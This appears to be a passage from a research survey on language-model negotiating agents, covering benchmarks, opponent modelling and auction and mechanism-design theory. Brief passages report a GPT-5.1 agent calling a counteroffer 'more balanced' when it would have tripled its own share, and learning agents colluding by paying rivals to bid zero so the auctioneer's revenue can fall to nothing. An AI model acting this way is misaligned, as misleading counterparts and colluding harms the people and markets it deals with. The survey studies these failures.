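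"Best" here meant the highest total for both people, so a model that favoured its own share could have failed this test while acting on its belief. Cui and Lin avoided this problem in another test, where they trained a smaller model to write out its probabilities before it acted, then replaced them with either the true order or a false one. The action changed on fewer than 2 percent of turns. For this model at least, the stated belief had almost no effect on the decision.

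### Nine models and a supply contract

Liang and Xu's audit compares what such agents achieve without help against a calculated benchmark. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one, and only the buyer knows which it is. The best order equals the average demand, because ordering one unit too many loses $30 and ordering one too few forgoes $30. With that order, the two sides have about $2,161 to share in a strong market and $961 in a weak one.

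The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which each supplied a flagship, a mid-range model and an older baseline model. Their instructions contained the profit formulas, both sides' patience and the chance of each kind of market, but no advice on what to offer. In the 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself for up to ten rounds. The rest of the 9,840 negotiations paired different models or varied the instructions. For comparison, Liang and Xu computed the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best response to the other's, given correctly revised beliefs.

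| Players | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-range models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | none |

If each round of delay reduces the surplus by as much as the instructions stated, the models kept only 66 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium. This overstates the practical loss, since two programs can get through a round in seconds. But the extra rounds do show that the models bargain differently from the equilibrium. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that the buyer accepts in a strong market and counters in a weak one, so the seller learns from the reply which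 market it is in. The models' opening offers as sellers averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the best orders for the two markets and therefore wrong in both.

Two of the baseline models made most of the bad deals. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss-making deal 36 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two are the only models in the study that don't reason before answering, so the order of the form may have contributed to their errors. In about four out of five bad deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. This mistake is easy to make because demand varies. Forty units at $60 come to $2,400, but a buyer in a weak market sells only about 36 of them on average and earns $2,161. A payment of $2,300 that seems to leave a profit of $100 therefore loses $139 on average.

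A few lines of ordinary code can catch an offer worse than no deal before the agent accepts it, and this check may still be worthwhile with newer models. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models haggle over the price of a single item. When the agents had no information about how much the other side valued the item, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 8.9 percent of negotiations.

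### Who got the surplus, and what the talking added

When copies of the same model bargained with each other, Liang and Xu's buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Since the same model was also the seller, a high share for the buyer is as much a sign of weak selling as of strong buying. The results from flagship models bargaining against each other are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller.

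Patience affected the split in the direction that theory predicts. Buyers got 71 percent when only they were patient, and 40 percent when only the seller was. The equilibrium shares are about 91 and 13 percent, so the models stayed much closer to an even split. Liang and Xu compared patience with three other factors: the class of model, the state of the market and who moved first. Together, the four factors explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained part. The comparison left out the model's provider.

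A principal can choose the patience figure in an agent's instructions, and it need not match the principal's true patience. When the buyer's true patience was 0.9, GPT-4o-mini earned about 278 more per negotiation with a stated patience of 0.7 than with 0.9. For sellers with a true patience of 0.9, stating 0.9 was best on average with all nine models. However, the instructions also told each agent the other side's stated figure. A real counterpart would have to infer it from the offers, so these results may not carry over to ordinary markets.

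Liang and Xu also tested the agents without messages, letting them exchange only numbers. The agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent, and the surplus fell from 95.4 to 92.8 percent of the maximum. This is a small loss for agents whose main advantage is supposed to be language, but these agents already knew the other side's profit formula.

Longer conversations helped agents more when they knew less about each other's values. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade two kinds of goods, and varied the length of the talks and what each agent knew about the other's values. Extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised the joint gains of GPT-5.1 agents by 30.6 percentage points when they had no such information, but by only 2.8 points when they knew the exact values. A longer conversation can therefore partly replace a model of the counterpart, although some of the benefit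 may come from the additional offers rather than the discussion.

An agent's description of its own offer can also be misleading. One GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", though the offer would have raised that agent's share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even trade.

### A language model to read, an estimator to remember

If language models are good at reading messages but unreliable at keeping track of beliefs, a designer can divide the work. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, extended Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian method in this way. The estimator holds a list of hypotheses about the counterpart, each with a weight for every issue and a value for every option. After each turn, GPT-4.1 reduces the message to a target and an attitude, such as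 a preference for a certain day. The estimator then updates the probability of each hypothesis *h*:

P(*h* | offer, message) ∝ P(offer | *h*) × P(message | *h*) × P(*h*).

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. An offer is more probable under *h* when its value to the counterpart is closer to what he should be demanding at that stage. The probability that he calls an issue important is that issue's share of the total weight.

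Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the student equally likely. In the first, price has a weight of 0.6, the day 0.2 and a lock 0.2. In the second, price has a weight of 0.3, the day 0.5 and a lock 0.2. If the student writes that he really needs the bicycle on Saturday, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5), or 71 percent. If his offer is also three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, that probability rises to 88 percent.

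The formula treats the offer and the message as separate evidence. If a student asks for Saturday in both, the second request may add no new information, but the estimator still counts it, which makes the estimate too certain. The method also assumes that people are truthful, so a student could pretend to want the lock and later give it up in exchange for a lower price. Konishi and colleagues suggest that a future version could give less weight to statements that don't fit a party's offers.

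The method was tested on a simulated dispute between six parties about a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. The table shows how often all six parties agreed in 500 runs of each method. Without explicit estimates, they agreed in 37 percent of runs.

| How agents estimate the others' preferences | Only the leading party estimates | All six estimate |
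|---|---|---|
| The language model guesses the numbers | 40% | 32% |
| Bayesian estimator, offers only | 45% | 56% |
| Bayesian estimator, offers and messages | 46% | 62% |

Most of the improvement came from the estimator. Reading the messages added six points when all parties did it and almost nothing when only the leader did. When a deal needed only five parties, including both with a veto, the offers-only version did slightly better, with 92 percent against 89.

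The direct guesses led to the fewest agreements, even though their average squared error was 163, close to the hybrid's 159 and lower than the offers-only estimator's 189. Konishi and colleagues suspect that the hybrid did better because its accuracy was more even across the parties. But its error still ranged from 99 for one party to 217 for another, so this explanation is tentative.

Cui and Lin also built a hybrid, and their tests show that its performance depends on how the work is divided. When the language model reread the whole conversation at every turn and scored each possible order of priorities, the resulting probabilities were clearly better than treating every order as equally likely. They were worse than that baseline when the model scored only the newest message and the scores were combined using Bayes' rule. A remark like "then I'd want two of those" is hard to interpret without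 the earlier messages.

### Card games nobody has played before

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can transfer their skill to games they can't recall from textbooks. It uses a program that invents card games with betting. In one game, players can look at an opponent's card at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip, a pair of jacks raises a hand's value, and each king lowers it. Twelve models played 50 such games in more than 40,000 matches. Each pair of models swapped seats and played again under the same conditions, which reduced the role of luck.

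GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, though its lead over the next three models could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below the average. In the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, the five frontier models they tested broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The ranking was nearly the same in six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This supports the claim that strategic skill in these models is fairly general.

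The study provides less evidence about modelling the opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows the equilibrium will average at least the value of the game against any opponent, but bargaining has no such guarantee. Each match was also a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so a model had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. Reasoning about hidden cards and later moves was associated with higher winnings in the games that required it, but reasoning about the opponent was not.

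The language models could use a model of their counterpart when given one. In another test, they played against fixed programs, and a written description of the program's strategy raised their winnings by 0.72 chips per game. In five solved games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played almost perfectly when they had the description. Without it, GPT-5.4 got 81 percent of the way from the worst possible response to the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71 percent.

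### Newer models and purpose-built programs

Newer models generally bargain better than older ones, though not every release is an improvement. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and temperament were hidden. Where a deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini got 19 percent of the surplus, GPT-5.4 53 percent and GPT-5.5 61 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 69 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.7, got 66 percent. The models' stated beliefs about the counterpart became no more accurate over ten rounds, so the better results don't seem to come from learning about the counterpart during the talks.

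Almost all of these models reached a deal nearly every time one was possible, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence of skill. The same is true in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business for a year and buy from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of the bargaining range, 81 percent, while an agent that took each supplier's first quote would have kept 50 percent.

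Models of the same generation can differ just as much. In Erdogan and colleagues' trading game, GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 98 percent of the possible joint gains when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods, while GPT-6 Luna agents achieved 69 percent. Knowing exact values instead of rankings improved Luna's results but worsened Sol's.

Simple programs are still worth comparing with language models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a program that moved 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer got 39 percent of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini but much less than the frontier models.

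More sophisticated programs outperformed smaller language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulated a freight market in which companies negotiate with carriers to ship their goods, and a matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead. It compared nine language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with the two strongest purpose-built engines, one that calculates which price has the highest expected value and one that has learned to imitate good offers. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better.

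Some of this was due to slow responses. DeepSeek-R1 70B reached a deal in only 2.5 percent of negotiations because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed on the researchers' single workstation. The tournament included no frontier models, and the two sides negotiated only a price, with six moves each. Neither side could propose another delivery date or explain a refusal, so the language models had little chance to use abilities that a pricing formula lacks.

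## Setting rules under which guessing the other side does not pay

An agent usually has to take the rules of a negotiation as given and guess about the other side. Economists who work on mechanism design look instead for rules under which an agent gains nothing by guessing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the rule determines who gets the item and what everyone pays.

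Rules are strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. An agent then only has to find out what its principal wants and report it, without modelling the other participants. A student with a cheap agent does as well as one with an expensive agent, because being better at predicting what others will do gives no advantage.

### Paying the second-highest bid

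The best-known example is the sealed second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose the woman auctions her bicycle to several students, who each submit one secret bid. The highest bidder gets the bicycle but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what a student who values the bicycle at $75 gains from three possible bids.

| Highest bid by anyone else | He bids $65 | He bids $75 | He bids $85 |
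|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| $70 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $80 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $95 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The honest bid of $75 is at least as good as the others in every row, and the same holds for any other numbers. Let *r* be the highest rival bid. If the student bids less than $75, the result changes only when *r* lies between his bid and $75, and then he misses a gain of 75 − *r*. If he bids more than $75, the result changes only when *r* lies between $75 and his bid, and then he wins at a loss of *r* − 75. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) explain in *Engineering Simplicity* that the key to Vickrey's argument is that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what he pays.

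In an auction where winners pay their own bids, a bidder's best bid depends on what she expects her rivals to bid, but in a second-price auction it is always what the item is worth to her.

The proof assumes that the student knows what the bicycle is worth to him. If another bidder has found a crack in the frame and bids low, the student would want to know her bid before making his own. He also has to trust the auctioneer. If the next-highest bid is $50, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a bid of $74 and reduce the student's gain from $25 to $1.

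### Why designers can restrict themselves to honest reports

The revelation principle removes the need to check every way of organising a negotiation, which would be impossible because there are endlessly many. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which people just report their preferences, that gives the same outcome and has honest reporting as an equilibrium.

The proof builds people's strategies into the rules. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the winner pays his own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half his value. Now suppose a platform asks for their values and bids half of each value for them. If a bidder who values the item at $80 reports that honestly, the platform bids $40, as he would have done himself. If he reports $60, it bids $30, which he could have bid before but didn't want to. So if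 no direct mechanism with honest reports can achieve a result, no haggling procedure can achieve it in equilibrium either.

The principle does not make every mechanism strategyproof. In this example, honesty is the best move only if the other bidder is honest too. If the other bidder reports half his value, the platform never bids more than $25 for him, and the bidder with a value of $80 does better to report $50. The platform also had to know the range of values to work out that it should halve the reports. The designer now has to predict how people will bid, instead of the agents.

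### Dividing twelve hours on a machine

Divide-and-choose, in which one person makes two piles and the other picks one, is not strategyproof for the divider, though it is often recommended as a fair rule that needs no trust. Suppose Ann and Bob share 6 day hours and 6 night hours on a machine, and Ann, who divides, values every hour at 10. If she puts 3 day hours and 3 night hours in each pile, she gets 60 whichever pile Bob takes.

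If she believes that Bob values day hours at 15 and night hours at 5, she may be able to do better. All twelve hours would be worth 120 to him, so he would take any pile worth more than 60. She puts slightly more than 4 day hours in one pile and the rest in the other. If she is right, he takes the first pile and leaves her the second, which is worth almost 80 to her. If he instead values all hours alike, he takes the larger pile and leaves her with about 40. So the uneven split is worth trying only if she thinks she is more than 50 percent likely to be right about him.

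*Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) gives the general method for the divider. A divider who knows the chooser's values ranks the goods by the ratio of his value to hers. He adds goods to her pile, starting with the lowest ratio, until she just prefers that pile, and he usually has to split only one good. A divider who is unsure of her values should often split several goods, because mixed piles make her choice more predictable. Dividing is much better than choosing when both players know each other's values, but choosing is better when they are very unsure and there are only a few goods.

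If Ann and Bob divide the machine every day, she can learn his values from his choices. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a divider can use what she learns to take a disproportionate share. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) measures how far Ann's total falls short of what she would get if she knew Bob's values from the start. If she may make a fixed number of cuts, at least two, and he always takes the piece he prefers, the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. Over 100 times as many days, her average daily loss therefore falls to about a tenth.

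Bob can protect himself by sometimes taking the worse piece to mislead Ann. If Ann doesn't know how much he is willing to sacrifice, any strategy that learns quickly against one type of Bob can leave her with a lasting daily loss against another. Either player can also hold the other to about half on average.

People are not very good at exploiting such rules. In Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi's *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018), 131 people divided virtual cakes with programs that always played honestly. They manipulated every procedure at least half the time. Knowing the other side's preferences did not always earn them more, because some then moved their cut in the wrong direction. About 80 percent made at least one move that was bound to hurt them. For example, a player saw her partner take the right-hand piece, and the next time she cut further to the left and got even less.

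### One buyer and one seller

In an auction, bidders' bids can set each other's prices, but a sale between one buyer and one seller has no other bids to use. Suppose a platform tries to copy the second-price auction by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither can change their own price, so both report honestly, and every worthwhile sale takes place. But if the bicycle is worth $40 to the woman selling it and $75 to the student buying it, the platform collects $40 and pays out $75. It has to cover the $35 difference itself, which equals the entire surplus from the sale.

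Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money. Their theorem applies when each side's value is private, the two values are independent, and the possible values overlap, so that nobody knows beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile. It holds even if the rules only have to work in equilibrium and need not be strategyproof.

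*Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, an introduction to the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of Erika, who may sell her piano to Peter. If the piano's value to each of them is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best possible rules lead to a sale only when Peter values it at least $25 more than Erika does. Under one such set of rules, both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if Peter's is higher. In equilibrium, Erika asks $51.67 if the piano is worth $40 to her, and Peter bids $48.33 if it is worth $60 to him. They miss a gain of $20 because Erika asks for more than the piano is worth to her and Peter bids less than it is worth to him.

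Under these best rules, the two get 84 percent of the possible surplus on average. A fixed price of $50, which each side can only accept or refuse, is strategyproof and gets 75 percent. If Erika instead names a single price and knows the range of Peter's values, they also get 75 percent, but she takes two-thirds of it. In this example, removing all guessing therefore gives the two sides as much total surplus as a skilled seller's offer, and 9 percentage points less than the best equilibrium.

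The theorem implies that no platform can make every worthwhile deal between two strangers happen while some information stays private, however capable their agents are and however well they model each other. It does not apply if everybody knows that a sale is worthwhile. If the seller's value is certainly below $50 and the buyer's certainly above $60, a fixed price of $55 always works. Larger markets also come close to full efficiency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that auctions in which many buyers and sellers name prices use private information better as the number of traders grows.

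Shared purchases run into a similar problem with money. Suppose three departments consider buying a machine for $90 and value it at $50, $40 and $20. Under a rule from Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, they buy it if their reported values add up to more than the price, and each pays the price minus what the other two reported. Each department then does best by reporting its true value. But they pay $30, $20 and $0, which is $40 short of the price. Rules without payments are even more limited. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that in quite general settings the only strategyproof rule lets one person decide everything.

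### Rules whose honesty people can see

Strategyproof rules help only if people understand that they should be honest, and many don't. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, cite a 2017 experiment on second-price auctions by the economist Shengwu Li, in which about half of the bids were honest and about 40 percent were too high. People also misreport when the stakes are large. Zhu and colleagues mention a study of the system that assigns American doctors to hospitals for training, in which some applicants submitted rankings that went against their own interests.

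Li argues that people can't easily see why honesty is safe. In a sealed second-price auction, the student's honest bid of $75 may gain him nothing, while a bid of $85 gains him $65 if the highest other bid is $10. To see that he should still bid $75, he has to notice that $75 would also have gained him $65 in that case, and then compare the two bids in every other case.

Li therefore proposed a stricter standard. Rules are obviously strategyproof if, whenever a person could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending clock auction meets this standard. The price rises steadily, each bidder can stay or leave, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If the clock shows $60, our student gains nothing by leaving and can't lose by staying until $75. Above $75, staying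 can't gain him anything and could lose him money, so he can decide when to leave without thinking about the other bidders.

People bid more accurately with the clock than in the sealed auction, although in theory the two give the same result. Shah and colleagues estimate from published experiments that the average error, as a percentage of the average correct bid, is 9.3 percent for sealed bids, 5.8 percent for a clock that hides when others leave, and 3.5 percent for a clock that shows it.

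But designers can't always use such rules. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) points out that Li left open which outcomes these rules can achieve. Under the standard procedure for assigning students to schools, students do best to rank schools honestly. According to Zhu and colleagues, this procedure has an obviously strategyproof version only when schools rank students in certain ways.

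### Language models as bidders

Older language-model agents also get this wrong, although they were expected to need less help. Zhu and colleagues had four models bid in auctions with three bidders, each with a private value from $0 to $49. The table shows how far the average bid was from the true value.

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
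| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

People usually bid too much in these auctions, while the models on average bid too little. The models' most common written plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only lowers the chance of winning. Averages also hide some errors, because bids that are too high offset bids that are too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku made both kinds of error, and its bids were off by about $2 on average.

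When the instructions asked the models to consider what their opponents would do, the average error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, lowered it from $3.20 to $1.95. So a counterpart model can do harm under these rules, even though a perfect reasoner would ignore it.

Newer models mostly avoid this problem. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the models' true values by only 3 cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, the average error rose to $8.70 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 had correctly derived the best bid for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A marketplace that relies on honest bids should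 therefore test its exact wording with the agents it expects to take part.

An auction's closing rule also affects when agents bid. In Shah and colleagues' simulation of an eBay-style market, when the auction had a fixed end, 63 percent of decisive bids came in the last period, compared with 7 percent when a late bid extended the auction. For the same reason, people bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed end, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended the time.

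### Lying to one's own agent

Strategyproof rules do not necessarily make users honest when they tell their own bidding agents what an item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two agents that bid against each other for the same kind of item many thousands of times. Each agent learns by keeping a weight for every possible bid and, after each auction, raising the weights of the bids that would have earned more. It never bids above the value its user has given it.

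Suppose the auctions are second-price and the two users report values of $1 and 50 cents. The first user's agent soon learns to bid more than 50 cents every time. The second user's agent then loses no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to prefer a bid of 50 cents to a bid of 10. Its bids stay spread out below 50 cents, and since they set the price, the first agent pays only about 27 cents on average.

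Now suppose the first user actually values the item at 40 cents. If he reports 40 cents, his agent always loses. If he reports $1, his agent always wins and pays about 27 cents, so he gains about 13 cents per auction. This doesn't contradict Vickrey's proof, which holds the other bids fixed. Here the exaggeration changes the other agent's bids, because an agent that always loses stops learning.

When winners pay their own bids, users again do best by reporting their values honestly. The losing agent can then win by bidding slightly more, so the price rises to about 50 cents. The user who exaggerated wins but pays 10 cents more than the item is worth to him. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this result for learning agents that rarely choose bids that have done poorly in the past, provided that their bidding settles into a stable pattern. In their simulations, the result seemed to hold without that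 condition.

The setting is narrow, with two bidders whose values never change. In auctions for two advertising slots, users can gain by exaggerating even when winners pay their own bids. If both users choose their reports strategically, they capture 89 percent of the total value and leave the auctioneer 11 percent, compared with 31 percent when both are honest. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found that users of such agents generally have reasons to misreport in other games too.

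Under second-price rules, exaggerating is also risky. A user gains from it only if the other user's reported value is below a limit, which is less than twice the exaggerating user's true value. To profit from exaggerating, a user therefore has to guess what the other user told his agent, so the guessing now happens between the users instead of between their agents.

Agents can also undermine the auction by colluding. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that if learning agents can pay each other, the agent that values the item most can pay the others a little to bid zero, which may reduce the auctioneer's revenue to zero. Strategyproof rules protect against a single dishonest bidder, but not against a group that shares the proceeds.

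### Markets built for agents

Several works argue that designers should pay as much attention to the market as to the agents in it. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) calls for explicit trading rules that can be formally analysed, partly so that agents can't benefit from how the system processes simultaneous orders. *Diagon* (2026) introduces a testbed where AI agents trade work and carry it out, and researchers can change the market's rules while leaving the decisions to the agents. In a simulation in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), the same agents gained or lost depending on the rule. The first live marketplaces for agents already combine tests of the agents with rules on registration, how often an agent may act, and what happens when a deal fails.

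The main alternative is to test and certify the agents and leave the market rules unchanged. *The Market Is the Reward* accepts that this would prevent many failures, but argues that better agents can shrink a market. Suppose half of all used bicycles are good, worth $80 to a buyer and $60 to the owner, and the other half are bad, worth $20 and $10. Only the owner knows which kind she has. A naive buyer who offers $60 gets a bicycle worth $50 on average. A rational buyer foresees this and offers at most $20, so nobody sells a good bicycle, and the $20 gain from each such sale is lost. A rule requiring independent inspection could fix this, which smarter buyers can't do by themselves.

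Designers also need to revise their assumptions about the participants. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of 60 years of research, notes that the theory has assumed people with fixed preferences who maximise their utility, and predicts that learning systems with a known architecture will take their place. This matters because in the second-price auctions between learning agents, rules that are strategyproof for a single sale gave users a reason to lie when software repeated the sale thousands of times.

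The people who set the rules have interests of their own. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* warns that those with the power to choose an institution may not choose the efficient one. For example, if the woman with the bicycle runs a second-price auction, she will want a minimum price. If buyers' values are spread evenly between $40 and $100, the minimum that earns her the most is $70, the same as her best single offer to one buyer. Bidders can still just bid what the bicycle is worth to them, but she has to estimate what they would pay, and the bicycle goes unsold if they all value it at less than $70.

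## Does a better model of the other side bring a better deal?

Four of the five views assume that evidence about a counterpart gives the agent an accurate model, that the model leads to better offers, and that better offers bring the principal a better deal. Only the designers who change the rules try to avoid relying on these assumptions.

Suppose the agent selling the bicycle is about to agree on $60 and a Wednesday handover when it learns that the student would value Saturday at $10 more. Saturday suits the woman just as well. If the agent offers Saturday for $68, she gains $8 and the student gains $2. If it offers Saturday for $60, he gains the whole $10. The agent's knowledge and the joint gain are the same in both cases, but only the $68 offer makes the woman it represents better off.

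Many older agents use a formula to turn beliefs into offers. De Weerd and colleagues' agents could gain from higher-order theory of mind because their programs calculated what each possible offer was worth given their beliefs. But a language model receives knowledge about the counterpart as more text, which may not affect the price it offers.

### What agents learn from a conversation

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models from two families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts in 160 pairs. Each contract had five issues with five possible levels each, for 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table of points. On one issue, both sides wanted the same level. On two others, one side cared much more than the other, so both could gain by trading one issue for the other.

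The models reached agreement in 96.2 percent of the negotiations, usually within about six turns. But only one of the 154 agreements (0.7 percent) was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, 76.6 percent of deals did not include the level that was best for both.

The figure for Pareto efficiency is harsh because a deal that falls just short of efficient counts as a failure. Li and colleagues therefore compared the agents with a random choice among the deals that both sides would accept, which loses 24.1 percent of the joint value. The agents did slightly better than this overall, but no better on the issue where the two sides shared an interest. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of the loss. Pairs allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6 percent and honest pairs lost 19.5 percent, a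 difference that could be random variation. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study lost only about 1 percent, but they had the other side's profit formula.

Li and colleagues then asked a language model to read each transcript from a negotiator's position and describe the counterpart. It named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. Its estimates of the counterpart's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its stated confidence averaged 0.54 when it was right about the top priority and 0.52 when it was wrong, so an agent could hardly use this confidence to decide when to ask another question.

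### Projecting one's own priorities

To find out where wrong guesses came from, Li and colleagues showed the same transcripts to a reader, also a language model, that had taken no part in the talks. The reader had a private table of points for deals of this kind, which matched the counterpart's real priorities in one version and ran against them in the other. It named the counterpart's top priority correctly 66.6 percent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 percent with the opposing one.

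The counterpart's words and offers were identical in both versions, so a reader who relied only on them would have given the same answers. The 15-point difference must therefore come from the reader's own table. This is egocentric projection, assuming that others want what you want. Someone who needs a bicycle for the weekend may conclude from the student's messages that he cares most about Saturday, while someone short of money may conclude from the same messages that he cares most about the price. Projection also explains why the matching table raised accuracy, because a reader who assumes that others share her priorities is right when they actually share them.

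Other changes had smaller effects. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of 5.3 points, and describing the counterpart as senior or junior made no difference. All the answers came from one model, so other models may project more or less.

Much of the joint gain in a negotiation comes from differences in what the two sides want, and an agent that projects its principal's preferences onto the other side will overlook them. Projection is still reasonable when the agent knows nothing else about a buyer, since he probably resembles other people, including the principal. People may be less prone to projection than agents. In Ficici and Pfeffer's data, a model in which people expected others to share their preferences predicted their behaviour less accurately than one in which they had no beliefs about others at all.

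Li and colleagues also checked whether more accurate guesses went with better deals. The half of the pairs with more accurate guesses lost 20.0 percent of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3 percent. This is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because the researchers measured accuracy after the negotiations and used a single model to make all the guesses, so many guesses came from a different model than the one that had bargained.

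### Ten terms of a car sale

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what the other side wanted so that they did not have to infer it. A buyer and a seller, both played by the model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, car model, interior and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. The researchers gave a ranked list of the counterpart's priorities to neither side, one side or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

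The table shows the average results. A utility of 0 is the worst deal a party could get, and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, and it was only 0.016 when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The evidence that the list helped the buyer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed the seller.

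The averages may overstate how well the informed seller does, because they may leave out failed negotiations, as the averages in the study's next experiment do. If so, counting each failure as zero gives the seller an average of 0.39 without the list and 0.31 with it.

By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with more than 70 percent accuracy. This was an easy test, since their instructions listed the priorities, but it shows that they had not overlooked the list.

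To see what the agents did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two measures. They first rescaled numerical terms to run from 0 to 1. The first measure is the concession toward the counterpart,

*c* = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ),

where Δ is the change in a term and *d* is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent thinks the counterpart wants more or less of it. The sum covers every term that the agent's reasoning mentions as something the counterpart cares about. The second measure is the agent's own gain,

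*g* = average of *s* × Δ,

taken over the terms that matter most to the agent, where *s* is +1 or −1 according to what the agent itself prefers.

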